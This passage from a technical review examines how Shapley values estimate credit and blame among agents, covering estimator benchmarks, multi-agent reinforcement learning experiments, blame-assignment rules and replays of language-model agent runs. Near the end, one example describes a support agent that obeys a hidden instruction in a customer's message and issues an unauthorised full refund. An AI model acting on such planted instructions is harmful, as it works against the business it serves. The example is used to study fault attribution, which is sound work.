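In a second, even noisier test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, by 1 unit on average, and every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in 100% of 1,000 training runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. REINFORCE probably learned little, since the researchers found that it drifted at random and ended up at the right action about half the time. By the formulas above, comparing the two possible first actions would take about 390,000 pairs of independent runs.

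These results show that the credits help an agent learn, which only requires them to be right on average, but not that the credit in any one run is correct. That still depends on the assumption of independent draws. The assumption matters less in the main experiment than it would for robot C, because the coin toss comes at step 2 and changing a later action never redraws it. The credits also depend on the baseline. In a small maze where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, all 13 steps received similar credit when the baseline was random actions, but the steps after the door received almost none when the baseline could already reach the goal.

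## Tests on games whose Shapley values are known

Researchers measure an estimator's error directly by testing it on games whose Shapley values they can compute exactly. With up to about 20 players, they can evaluate every coalition. Larger games need a special structure, such as a value function built from decision trees.

Most of these games are used to explain a model's prediction. The players are the model's inputs, and a coalition's value is the model's prediction when the inputs in the coalition keep their actual values and the rest take baseline values. Finding a coalition's value usually takes a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time, which is rarely true when agents have to be run in a simulator.

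### Early comparisons

In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues tested whether carefully chosen orders give better estimates than random ones. One of their methods, kernel herding, builds a sample one order at a time. At each step it draws random candidates and keeps the one least similar to the orders already in the sample. In one version, two orders are less similar the more pairs of players they put in opposite sequence, so an order is least similar to its reverse. Other methods turn orders into points on a high-dimensional sphere and pick points that are well spread out.

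They compared these methods with random orders, reversed pairs and stratified sampling, partly on boosted decision trees whose exact Shapley values were known. For the same number of model evaluations, the new methods had a smaller root-mean-square error. Kernel herding can also guarantee that the error shrinks as 1/M for M orders instead of 1/√M, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many orders instead of a hundred. But this guarantee assumes exact coalition values. The error from random outcomes still shrinks only as 1/√M, however the investigator picks the orders.

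Kolpaczki and colleagues tested SVARM and Stratified SVARM on three artificial games whose Shapley values have simple formulas, so they could use many players.

- In the airport game, a coalition of planes pays for the longest runway that any of them needs.
- In the shoe game, each player owns a left or a right shoe, and a coalition's value is the number of pairs it can make.
- In a sum of unanimity games, each of several groups earns a fixed amount, but only if all its members are present.

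They measured squared error, averaged over players and 100 repetitions, at a range of budgets. Stratified SVARM was clearly more accurate than random orders and KernelSHAP. Plain SVARM, which does not separate coalitions by size, rarely matched the stratified version.

This lead disappeared in three explanation games with 14 players each. The players were the words of a film review in one game, the regions of an image in another and the entries in a census record in the third. KernelSHAP performed about as well as a variant of Stratified SVARM that never looks up the same coalition twice, and both did better than the other methods. Kolpaczki and colleagues suspect that the smaller number of players is partly why, because updating every player's estimate from each value helps more in a large game.

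Avoiding repeated coalitions makes sense in a game with 16,384 exact values, because looking up the same value twice adds no information. It would help less with rollouts, because their outcomes are random and a second run of the same coalition does add information.

### Eight prediction games

The most detailed figures come from Witter and colleagues, who used eight prediction models with 12 to 101 inputs. The four models with fewer than 30 inputs were neural networks, and they found the exact Shapley values for these by evaluating every coalition. The four larger models were random forests, whose exact Shapley values can be computed from the structure of the trees. Each estimator received 40 coalition values per input, from 480 for the smallest model to 4,040 for the largest.

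Their error measure is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for an estimate that gives every player zero. The table shows averages over at least ten runs, multiplied by 10,000.

| Estimator | Bike rentals (16 players) | Health survey (79 players) | Crime rates (101 players) | Mean of all eight games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
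| Tree surrogate, cross-fitted | 6.2 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Leverage SHAP | 19.1 | 0.093 | 0.65 | 4.57 |
| Additive surrogate, cross-fitted | 22.0 | 0.084 | 0.59 | 5.35 |
| KernelSHAP | 28.1 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 8.76 |
| Random orders | 58.7 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 14.8 |

Even random orders did well here. Their mean of 14.8 corresponds to a combined error of about 4% of the size of the true values, compared with about 1% for the tree surrogate.

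On average, the tree surrogate's error was an eleventh of the error of random orders, but the gap varied greatly between games, from about 800-fold for the health survey to fourfold for crime rates. In a game about house prices, all five methods were almost exact. The surrogate's average lead over Leverage SHAP was 3.8-fold on the neural networks and 2.7-fold on the larger games, which are forests and so might seem to favour a surrogate made of trees.

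The ranking also depends on the budget. With only a few evaluations per player, the tree surrogate was less accurate than KernelSHAP, since trees need more data to fit well. As the budget rose towards 640 evaluations per player, the tree surrogate often had the lowest error, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

Cross-fitting makes the estimates unbiased and did little harm to accuracy. With additive surrogates, the mean error was 17% higher than with Leverage SHAP, which fits the same kind of surrogate without cross-fitting. With trees, Witter and colleagues compared the two versions in 112 combinations of a dataset and an index, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, and cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of them. The error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. Cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long to compute because it trains ten surrogates instead of one, but the extra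 time would hardly matter if each coalition value took minutes of rollouts.

### Small budgets and adaptive choice

ShaplEIG uses earlier results to choose each coalition to evaluate, which should help most when evaluations are scarce. Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 games with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations, repeating each test 30 or 100 times. Some games were used to explain predictions. Others divided a model's accuracy among its inputs, training data or settings, which meant retraining a model to evaluate each coalition.

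ShaplEIG had the lowest mean squared error at every budget in most games. When another method overtook it, the gap was small and soon closed. Only the tree surrogate of Witter and colleagues sometimes came close. This is compatible with the weak results for trees at small budgets, because 512 evaluations is a large budget for a small game. It allows 32 evaluations per player with 16 players, but only about 5 with 101. In the four games with eight or nine players, it is enough to evaluate every coalition.

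To see which part of ShaplEIG produced the gain, Rundel and colleagues also kept its Gaussian process but changed how it chose coalitions. Drawing coalitions as Leverage SHAP does was sometimes nearly as good. Choosing the coalition whose predicted value was most uncertain was often worse than choosing at random, because evaluating such a coalition may reveal little about the others. In the games with 60 or more players, ShaplEIG itself was slightly behind for the first 100 evaluations, perhaps because it had not yet identified which players mattered.

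ShapleyOG is much faster than ShaplEIG, which made larger budgets practical, and its error was on average only about 3% higher. Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, using 256 to 8,192 evaluations and 30 repetitions. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget. OddSHAP, which fits a polynomial to the odd part of the game, came closest, but ShapleyOG at best matched its accuracy with about half as many evaluations. The table gives ShapleyOG's average rank among the seven methods in some of the games, where 1 is best.

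| Game | Players | 256 evaluations | 2,048 evaluations | 8,192 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Census income | 14 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| House prices | 15 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ShapleyOG's average rank was 1.0 at every budget in all five games with 64 or more players. Its weaker results were all in games with at most 20 players, and in several of these it fell behind as the budget grew. Rundel and colleagues do not know which features of a game cause this. With 14 players, 8,192 evaluations are half of all coalitions, so there is less to gain from choosing them well.

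Choosing coalitions adaptively also takes computing time. If computing each coalition value takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG has the lower error for the same total time. Estimating a coalition value from rollouts usually takes much longer than 0.1 seconds.

### Noise added to the coalition values

Witter and colleagues repeated their tests with normally distributed noise added to every coalition value. The tree surrogate was still the most accurate method overall, often by several orders of magnitude when the noise was small, but its lead narrowed as the noise grew.

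A better surrogate reduces the prediction errors, but the correction step still passes on the noise in the rollouts. Once that noise dominates, improving the surrogate helps much less, but reusing each rollout for all agents still cuts the variance by a factor of about eleven for 50 agents. Leverage SHAP also reuses every rollout, and by a similar calculation it passes on about as little noise.

Noise can easily dominate, as it does in an experiment by Heese and colleagues where the players are twelve inputs of a regression model. The inputs' coalition variances range from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The noise they added to the measured accuracies gives a single marginal contribution a noise variance of 0.0011, which is 22 times the largest coalition variance and over five million times the smallest. A milder noise variance of 0.0002 is still four times the largest coalition variance.

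The next table shows how many independent contributions it takes to estimate an input's share to within 0.001 at 95% confidence, under the normal approximation.

| Noise variance | Input with the smallest coalition variance | Input with the largest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 193 |
| 0.0002 | 769 | 961 |
| 0.0011 | 4,226 | 4,418 |

With the stronger noise, the two inputs need almost the same number of samples, although their coalition variances differ by a factor of 250,000. Even a perfect choice of coalitions would reduce the number of samples by at most about 4%, or 20% with the milder noise. When noise is this strong, an investigator can decide how many samples to take from a few repeated rollouts of typical coalitions, before knowing anything about the agents' shares.

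### From predictions to accidents

Additive surrogates do well on these prediction games, which suggests that many of the games are close to additive. Accidents often happen only when several things go wrong at once, which makes blame harder to estimate even from exact values. Suppose a harm occurs only if ten particular agents out of 50 are all active. With 40 coalition values per agent, sampling random orders gives a relative squared error of about 0.2, over a hundred times its average of 0.0015 in the eight prediction games. For the hundred fishermen, the error is about 2.5, which is worse than assigning no blame to anyone. Stratified SVARM gives the fishermen's exact shares after 1,141 of the 4,000 values. A method's rank on prediction games can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on accidents.

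The artificial games that Kolpaczki and colleagues used are closer to accidents. In the airport game, a plane that needs a short runway adds nothing once a plane that needs a longer one has joined, much as one agent's recklessness can make another's redundant. A unanimity game has value only when every member of a particular group has joined, like the harm that needs ten agents. Stratified SVARM's results on these games are therefore some of the best evidence that it can handle such interactions. The shoe game is easier than it looks. With equal numbers of left and right shoes, each contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation equals the player's share, compared with about ten times the share for a fisherman.

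The large games used in these tests are also a biased sample. Researchers can compute exact Shapley values for 60 or more players only if the game has a convenient structure, and a team of agents in a simulator may have none. ShapleyOG consistently ranked first in the large games, but it may not do so for such teams.

Noise is probably an even bigger difference. Suppose 50 agents contribute equally to a risk of 0.18, the outcome noise is 0.1 in every coalition, and the investigator runs 40 rollouts per agent. Noise alone gives a relative squared error of about 390 with random orders and 35 with methods that reuse each rollout for every agent. Reducing the combined error to 10% of the size of the true shares would take about 79 million rollouts with random orders and 7 million with reuse.

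The advantage of reusing rollouts therefore carries over to agents, whatever the type of harm, as long as noise dominates. Cross-fitting also remains unbiased if the noise averages to zero and is independent between rollouts. The large differences in accuracy between surrogates may not appear with agents, because they come mainly from games with exact values.

It is still unclear how well adaptive choice works with random outcomes. ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG treat each coalition value as almost exact, so after one rollout that ends in a collision, the model would estimate that coalition's risk at close to 100%. The method could then use much of the rollout budget on a harmless robot. Allowing for noise in the model should help. Rundel and colleagues prove that ShapleyOG's use of complementary coalitions remains valid when the noise is independent and normally distributed with equal variance.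 But the noise in collision outcomes is not normally distributed, and its variance differs between coalitions.

Some of the games require retraining a model, and training is itself random. However, Rundel and colleagues mostly used stored coalition values and measured the error against the Shapley values of the stored game. Their results therefore show how well ShaplEIG recovers the shares in one random draw of the game, but not how well it estimates the average over many draws.

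None of these comparisons combines random outcomes with harms that either happen or do not, but an investigator could run such a test on a small team. For ten agents, computing the reference values from 1,000 one-second rollouts of each coalition would take 12 days on one computer. Each agent's reference blame would have a standard error of at most 0.0034.

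## Experiments with trained agents in simulated environments

The games with known answers contained no agents that act. Other researchers have estimated Shapley values for teams of agents in simulators, where every coalition value comes from running the agents' policies. The main studies, from 2021 to 2025, have reference values only for small teams, and most divide a team's reward rather than a harm.

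### Sampled estimates and full enumeration

In 2021, Heuillet and colleagues trained teams of three predators to catch a faster prey in a simple simulated world. They trained five teams this way, with different results. To estimate a predator's share of its team's reward, they drew 1,000 random coalitions and ran each one twice, once with the predator and once with a stand-in. To get reference values, they ran all eight coalitions for 1,000 episodes each and applied the Shapley formula to the average rewards.

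When the predators were equally fast, the estimates differed from the reference values by 5% on average. In a second experiment, the predators had speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the prey had a speed of 1.3. The average difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest. The slowest predator's share was close to zero, so a small absolute error was a large percentage of it.

The reference values were noisy too. If the outcome noise is the same in every coalition, their standard error is about half that of the estimates. Sampling also took 6,000 episodes for three predators, while running each of the eight coalitions about 280 times (2,240 episodes in total) would have been at least as accurate. By the same calculation, running every coalition takes fewer episodes for teams of up to nine agents, because sampling uses separate pairs of runs for each agent.

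It is also unclear whether the method estimates Shapley values, because Heuillet and colleagues describe each coalition only as a random subset of the agents. If every subset is equally likely, the average is the Banzhaf value. This would be hard to notice with three predators, because the two values differ only for reward that requires all three. The Shapley value gives each predator a third of that reward, and the Banzhaf value a quarter.

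As further evidence, they point out that the predators with larger shares also caught the prey more often. But a catch shows only which predator touched the prey, and another predator may have driven it into a corner. After an accident, the corresponding evidence would be which robots collided, and an investigator knows that before estimating blame.

The more recent *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) attributes outcomes to two or three agents in four environments, including a grid, a predator-prey game and a set of traffic lights. It reports no exact Shapley values, although they are easy to compute for teams this small. The agents followed greedy rules of varying skill instead of trained policies, and random actions replaced those of missing agents. Each environment ran for only 20 to 25 episodes. The method samples 15 coalitions for two agents, which form only 4, and 12 for three agents, which form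 only 8. The scores were repeatable, with a standard deviation below 0.05 across runs, but this does not show that they are correct.

Some of the reported Shapley values for the grid appear to be leave-one-out scores. Replacing one agent lowered the average reward from 7.69 to 2.82, and replacing the other lowered it to 2.36. These drops, 4.87 and 5.33, equal the reported Shapley values. With two agents, leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values only if the agents do not interact, but Weinberg reports a positive interaction between them. Another passage gives the leave-one-out scores as 4.20 and 5.80.

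The study's measure of interaction can also have the wrong sign. It subtracts two agents' leave-one-out scores from their joint effect. For robots A and B this gives 0.18 − 0.16 − 0.14 = −0.12, although the true interaction is +0.12. The measure would therefore suggest that the robots offset each other's danger, when they are much more dangerous together. If Shapley values replaced the leave-one-out scores, the measure would always be zero for a team of two.

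### Stand-ins and real removal

To simulate an agent's absence, Heuillet and colleagues preferred making it idle to giving it random actions or another agent's actions. But they compared each estimate only with reference values that used the same substitute, so they did not measure which substitute came closest to actually removing the agent.

In Harvest, an apple-gathering game with six agents, the analysis with idle stand-ins gave five agents nearly equal shares and the sixth a share close to zero. Recordings showed the sixth agent wandering around without picking any apples. The researchers then removed it from the map completely and repeated the analysis. The team's reward stayed at about 450 units and the other agents' shares hardly changed, as they should when a null agent leaves.

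This was an easy test for idle stand-ins, because an agent that picks nothing has much the same effect whether it is wandering, idle or absent. The choice of stand-in matters more when an idle agent gets in the way. For example, a parked robot can block an aisle and force the others to drive around it. Its Shapley blame is then the difference between the effects of driving and blocking, so even a dangerous driver may get little blame or negative blame.

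### Scoring one step at a time

Whole episodes are expensive to repeat. In 2021, 1,000 samples for each of five agents in Harvest took Heuillet and colleagues about ten hours on a desktop processor. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a cheaper score for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). They call it Agent Importance, and it is an average of leave-one-out scores for single time steps:

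1. Before each step, copy the environment once for every agent.
2. Let all the agents act in the original and record the team's reward for that step.
3. In each copy, make one agent do nothing while the others take the same actions as in the original, and record the reward again.
4. Subtract each copy's reward from the original reward, and average the differences over all steps.

The two runs in each comparison start from the same state, so earlier luck cancels out. If the copied state includes the simulator's random number generator, the chance events within the step can match too.

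Mahjoub and colleagues timed the method in a foraging game, where agents on a grid collect food. The table lists the time per step in seconds, averaged over three runs.

| Agents | No scores | Agent Importance | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 8,065 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 1.7 | too slow to finish |

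Computing exact Shapley values for 20 agents took about two and a quarter hours per step. One random order of 20 agents needs 21 coalition values, the same number as Agent Importance. An investigator could draw a new order at every step and average the credits over the episode. This would give an unbiased estimate of the average Shapley value per step, using as many simulator steps as Agent Importance. The estimates for individual steps would be noisier, but averaging over the many steps in an evaluation would reduce the noise.

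#### What the correlations measure

Agent Importance correlated with exact Shapley values at 0.97 on average for two agents and 0.96 for three and four. It also correlated strongly with the agents' individual rewards, which the foraging and warehouse simulators record but the agents never receive. Mahjoub and colleagues conclude that Agent Importance can be used in place of the Shapley value.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers averaged them over agents, so each correlation apparently compares a single agent's two scores across evaluations during training. Both scores rise as the team learns to earn more reward, so they can be highly correlated even if they rank the agents differently.

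Correlation also ignores scale. In two of the foraging tasks, a pair of agents can collect food only together. When they do, leave-one-out gives each agent the whole reward, and the Shapley value gives each half. The leave-one-out scores are twice the Shapley values at every step, but the two are perfectly correlated.

Agreement on rankings is a more useful test. Mahjoub and colleagues measured it in a simplified version of the game StarCraft II. With three identical soldiers, the two scores ranked the agents the same way nearly 100% of the time. With five soldiers of two types, agreement fell to 90% for two soldiers of the same type and stayed near 100% for the others.

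#### Whether the tasks test leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out scores fail when several agents are each sufficient for an outcome or when several are all necessary. The warehouse tasks rarely involve either case. A robot earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf, and making any other robot idle for that step usually doesn't change the reward. Both the leave-one-out and Shapley scores then give the delivering robot all the credit, so the reward rule nearly guarantees that they agree.

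Some of the agreement in the warehouse may come from robots that hardly delivered anything, because when most rewards are zero, most scores are zero too. The main warehouse comparison used a training method called VDN, which averaged 0.07 on these tasks, compared with 0.83 for the best method. With the two most successful methods, even the Shapley values sometimes matched the ranking by individual reward less than 90% of the time.

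Foraging is a better test. Each agent has a level, and agents next to a piece of food can collect it if their levels add up to at least the food's level. In one version, three agents have levels 1, 2 and 3, and every piece of food has level 3. If all three collect a piece together, the strongest agent could have collected it alone, and so could the other two together. The food would still be collected without any one agent, so all the leave-one-out scores are zero, but the Shapley values are 2/3 for the strongest agent and 1/6 for each of the others.

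Mahjoub and colleagues found that, as expected, higher-level agents had higher average scores in this version. They do not report how often all three agents collected the same piece of food. Agents trained to maximize reward have good reason to spread out on a grid of 225 squares with three pieces of food.

#### Harm that appears later

A per-step score misses harm that appears after the step that caused it. Suppose robot B drops a crate in an aisle at step 10, and robot A hits it at step 50. B's action causes no immediate harm at step 10, so B's score is zero. At step 50 the crate is already there, and only stopping A would prevent the collision, so A gets all the blame. Exact Shapley values for single steps give the same result, so comparing the score with them cannot reveal the error. Mahjoub and colleagues also calculated their Shapley values per step.

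In Harvest, the error would even reverse the sign. An agent that picks a tree's last apple raises the team's reward at that step, so its score rises too. The tree then produces no more apples, but this loss is spread over later steps, when making the agent idle would not bring the tree back.

The StarCraft tasks have a similar problem with assigning credit. In one battle, the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early. A dead soldier's score is zero for the rest of the episode, even if the survivors win because of its death. Mahjoub and colleagues treat these low scores as correct. That is reasonable if the scores measure contributions at each step, but not if they measure contributions to the victory.

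An investigator could detect more of the delayed harm by letting each copy keep running after the changed action. With 20 agents and a horizon of 50 steps, this would take more than 1,000 simulator steps for every step of the original run. The randomness in the copies would also diverge as they ran. The comparison would still involve only one changed action, whereas calculating Shapley blame involves replacing the agent's policy throughout the run.

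### When an improvement raises blame

In a 2021 study, Triantafyllou and colleagues tested rules for assigning blame rather than the accuracy of blame estimates. They defined harm as the reward a team loses by not acting optimally, and a coalition's value as the extra reward the team could get if the coalition's members switched to their best response. The environments were small enough to calculate expected rewards directly from known probabilities, so random outcomes added no noise.

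One of their requirements is performance monotonicity. If an agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, and the team does at least as well as before, that agent's blame must not rise. Shapley blame can violate this, for example in a two-agent game where each agent chooses 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0, and 0.9 otherwise. Agent 2 always chooses 0.

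| | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Team's reward | 0 | 0.9 |
| Loss compared with the best result | 2 | 1.1 |
| Loss that agent 1 could avoid alone | 2 | 1.1 |
| Loss that agent 2 could avoid alone | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley blame of agent 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Shapley blame of agent 2 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 1's improvement nearly halves the team's loss, but its blame rises from 1 to 1.1. Before the change, either agent could have avoided the whole loss by choosing 2, so they shared the blame. After the change, agent 2 can no longer help, so agent 1 is blamed for all of the remaining loss. The blames are the same if the stand-in always chooses 2, so the best-response baseline does not explain the rise.

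In a simulated grid of 64 squares, an agent could also lower its Shapley blame by acting on a wrong assumption about its partner. One agent steers a vehicle towards a goal, and a second agent can override any move for a small penalty. The first agent makes the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows its own, partly mistaken policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the second agent on different assumptions about that probability. The team does best when the assumption is correct, so the second agent should then get the least blame. Leave-one-out scores met this requirement, but Shapley blame did not.

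Average participation is a proposed compromise. For each coalition, it splits the loss that the coalition could have avoided equally among those members who matter to at least one coalition. It then averages these amounts over all nonempty coalitions. The total blame never exceeds the loss, and the method satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

However, average participation can leave most of the loss unassigned. The researchers tested it in the game described earlier in which four agents always take the upper of two paths. Agents 1 to 4 have weights 1 to 4, and the team earns its reward if the weights on the lower path reach a threshold. The formula assigns the following fractions of the loss:

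| Threshold | Coalitions able to reach it | Loss assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| 7 | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| 9 | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| 10 | 1 of 15 | 7% |

With a threshold of 10, Shapley blame assigns each agent a quarter of the loss, although no agent could have changed the result without the other three. Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider a rule that never blames a group for more than its members could have avoided without the other agents. In this game, that rule assigns no blame when the threshold is 7 or more. Whether that is fair depends on whether the agents could have coordinated, which the coalition values do not show.

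### Blame when policies are uncertain

An investigator may have to infer the agents' policies from records of their behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that uncertainty about the policies never raises an agent's blame above what it would be if they were known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

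They compared three ways of calculating Shapley blame from uncertain policies:

- Using the best estimate of each policy typically gave some agents too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.
- Using the plausible set of policies under which the team does best kept the total blame from being too high, but a single agent could still get too much.
- Calculating the lowest plausible blame separately for each agent never gave anyone too much.

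The last method is Blackstone-consistent, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew. It was also slower, taking about 92 seconds in the four-agent game instead of 2. Leave-one-out scores left even more unassigned, and their Blackstone-consistent form assigned no blame to anyone even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

In the example of the three warehouse robots, small estimation errors can leave blame unassigned. If the investigator knows each coalition's collision probability only to within 0.01, a marginal contribution is overestimated by 0.02 in the worst case, so the rule deducts 0.02 from each robot's blame. A gets 0.08, B gets 0.06 and C gets nothing, which leaves 0.04 of the 0.18 unassigned. If the probabilities are known only to within 0.05, the rule assigns no blame to any robot.

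With rollouts, an investigator could follow a similar rule by assigning each agent only the blame at the lower end of its confidence interval. The guarantee would then hold with high probability rather than with certainty. After 1,350 random orders, A's estimated blame had a margin of error of 0.02, so if the estimate were 0.10, the investigator would assign A 0.08.

Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame can also cause harm, because agents that face reduced penalties have less reason to behave well. Such under-blaming would be common in large teams. In the earlier example of 50 agents with equal shares of 0.0036, an uncertainty of 0.01 is enough to excuse them all.

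### From credit for reward to blame for harm

Some of these results apply directly to harm. If the harm is the team's lost reward, an agent's blame is its credit with the sign reversed, because the Shapley value is linear. The same runs therefore give both estimates, with the same errors.

But a team's reward can hide how the agents affect each other. Suppose two foragers, X and Y, each gather 100 apples when the other is idle. When both are active, X gathers 110 and Y gathers only 60, because X strips the trees near Y. The team's reward is 170 and each forager's Shapley value is 85, even though X's activity reduces Y's harvest by 40 apples and Y's activity increases X's by 10.

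To find harm to others, an investigator would have to record each agent's reward separately. For each possible victim, the investigator would keep that agent active in every run and use the Shapley value to divide its loss among the other agents. A run of one coalition provides data about every active member, so the investigator can use it for several victims. Harvest and the foraging game both have individual rewards, so they suit this test.

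Niu and colleagues' method for car crashes and Tang and colleagues' method for simulated societies divide blame for a harm rather than credit for a team's reward. But both start from one recorded event, so their results do not show how accurately sampling estimates blame for expected harm.

Noise is likely to be worse for harm than for reward. A team of predators or foragers can earn reward many times in an episode, but a serious accident may happen in only one episode in a hundred. Detecting an agent responsible for half of a harm that rare, with 80% power at the 5% level, would take about 4,900 orders under the earlier formula, so the 1,000 samples per agent in the predator experiments would not be enough.

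The agreement between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values may also be weaker for harm. Training for a shared reward discourages duplicated effort, since a second agent beside the same food often adds nothing, but it does not discourage duplicated faults in the same way. If two robots both ignore a stop signal and either one alone would cause the crash, correcting only one does not improve the reward, so training may leave both faults in place. Both robots would then receive leave-one-out scores of zero for the crash.

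## Replays and logs of language-model agent teams

Agents that run on large language models are harder to rerun than the agents in the previous section because every decision requires a call to the model, the model's answers vary, and many agents act through tools such as email or payment systems. Most researchers therefore start from a single recorded run. Some replay it with changes, and others only read the log.

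### Replaying recorded actions

Tang and colleagues studied a simulated economy and a simulated stock market with 10 agents each, and a social network with 20. They treated each single action as a player and replaced removed actions with safe ones. The safe action was working and consuming at a fixed rate in the economy, holding the current portfolio in the stock market, and neither posting nor reacting to posts in the social network.

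To test the accuracy of random orders, they ran the economy and the market with four agents for five steps. With only 20 actions, they could compute exact Shapley values for comparison. The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values, where 1 means identical proportions. Each range covers five language models.

| Orders | Economy | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931–0.976 | 0.663–0.969 |
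| 100 | 0.972–0.986 | 0.950–0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.991–0.997 | 0.995–0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.999–1.000 |

Cosine similarity makes errors look small. At 0.991, the combined error is still at least 13% of the size of the exact values.

Every action in these replays is either recorded or a fixed safe one, so no language model makes a decision and only the simulator's own random events could vary. Tang and colleagues do not say whether they hold these events fixed. If they hold them fixed, every coalition value is exact, and the test measures only the error from sampling orders.

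The market results fit this explanation. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√M, so ten times as many orders should cut the gap between the similarity and 1 to a tenth. With Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 0.05 at 100 orders to 0.005 at 1,000. But in the economy with GPT-4o mini, it fell only from 0.009 at 1,000 orders to 0.005 at 10,000. Random events that differ between replays could cause this, because they would add noise to the reference values too.

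The economy's full runs lasted about 34 steps, or 338 actions. With 1,000 orderings of these actions, explaining one event takes 338,000 re-simulations. This is practical only because the replays make no model calls. If the agents queried the model again for each kept decision, the same orderings would take about 57 million calls.

#### Deleting the most dangerous actions

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring actions were dangerous by replacing them with safe ones and measuring how much the risk fell. They compared Shapley values with random scores, two methods that ask a language model to score every action, and a method labelled "Agent Tracer". Agent Tracer is the name of a trained model for finding failures, but they tested a leave-one-out score under that name. The table shows the average fall in risk across the five language models after replacing the ten highest-scoring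 actions.

| Source of the scores | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 37% | 60% | 22% |
| Leave-one-out | 14% | 43% | 22% |
| Model judge with a list of failure types | −5% | 1% | 6% |
| Model judge without the list | 1% | −1% | 7% |
| Random | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The model judges did no better than random scores. Shapley values did best in the economy and the market, but in the social network the leave-one-out score did just as well and takes much less computation.

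The test measures what happens when ten actions change together and all the others stay as recorded. It can show that a list contains dangerous actions, but not that each action's share is right. Even the list can fail, as in the economy with Qwen-Plus, where replacing the three actions with the highest Shapley values raised the risk by 32%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a few agents usually drive extreme events, because the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores was often above 0.4. The coefficient is 0 if all scores are the same size and close to 1 if one agent has nearly the whole total. But ten scores drawn at random from a normal distribution around zero would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.37, and twenty would have about 0.39. The social network's averages of 0.33 to 0.40 therefore don't indicate unusual concentration. The economy's averages of 0.46 to 0.61 are better evidence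 of it.

### Redrawing one agent's decisions

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah describes, keeps the language model's randomness. It analyses a single agent's run, with the steps as the players. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation.

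To test a step, the system restores the exact state before it, samples a new decision from the same model and continues the run to the end. Repeating this many times estimates the probability of a bad outcome. However, redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so a new order lookup may appear to prevent the refund only because the system also redraws the agent's refund decision.

Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision changes the outcome, with a confidence interval for the effect that excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision to give the refund. The result depends on the number of reruns. If a new decision at the critical step would prevent the harm only 5% of the time, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of showing no effect, and the rule would then select an earlier step.

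The rule also picks out only one step, even when it takes two to cause the harm. For such cases, the system estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the steps and the reverse of each ordering. Steps in a coalition keep their recorded actions, and the model redraws the actions for the other steps. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each of those two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3.

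| Faulty steps kept as recorded | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Each faulty step's exact value is the average of 0.30 − 0.09 and 1 − 0.30, which is 0.455. The system estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the harmless third step. The estimates summed to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier faulty step, because redrawing it also redraws the later one, and 0.70 for the later step, for a sum of 1.61.

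The test shows that the estimator works when the steps are simple random draws, but it involved no language model. The baseline draws each new decision from the same policy as the old one, so the scores only show which decisions made this run worse than a typical run. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time, no step would get any blame. An investigator would then need one of the system's other interventions, such as deleting the instruction or switching to another model.

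### From steps to whole agents

If the players are whole agents that keep their policies, the same policy cannot serve as the baseline, because replacing an agent with a copy of itself changes nothing and every agent's blame would be zero. The baseline has to be a different policy, such as another model or a fixed script.

The investigator also has to decide what the other agents receive from the stand-in. If a team loses its reviewer, the writer might get no comments, get automatic approval or wait forever. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that specifying which agents are kept or removed therefore does not fully define what an attribution measures. It instead emphasises the recorded run, in which agents pass on and reuse each other's messages. The record can show whose work went into the result, but not what would have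 happened without a particular agent.

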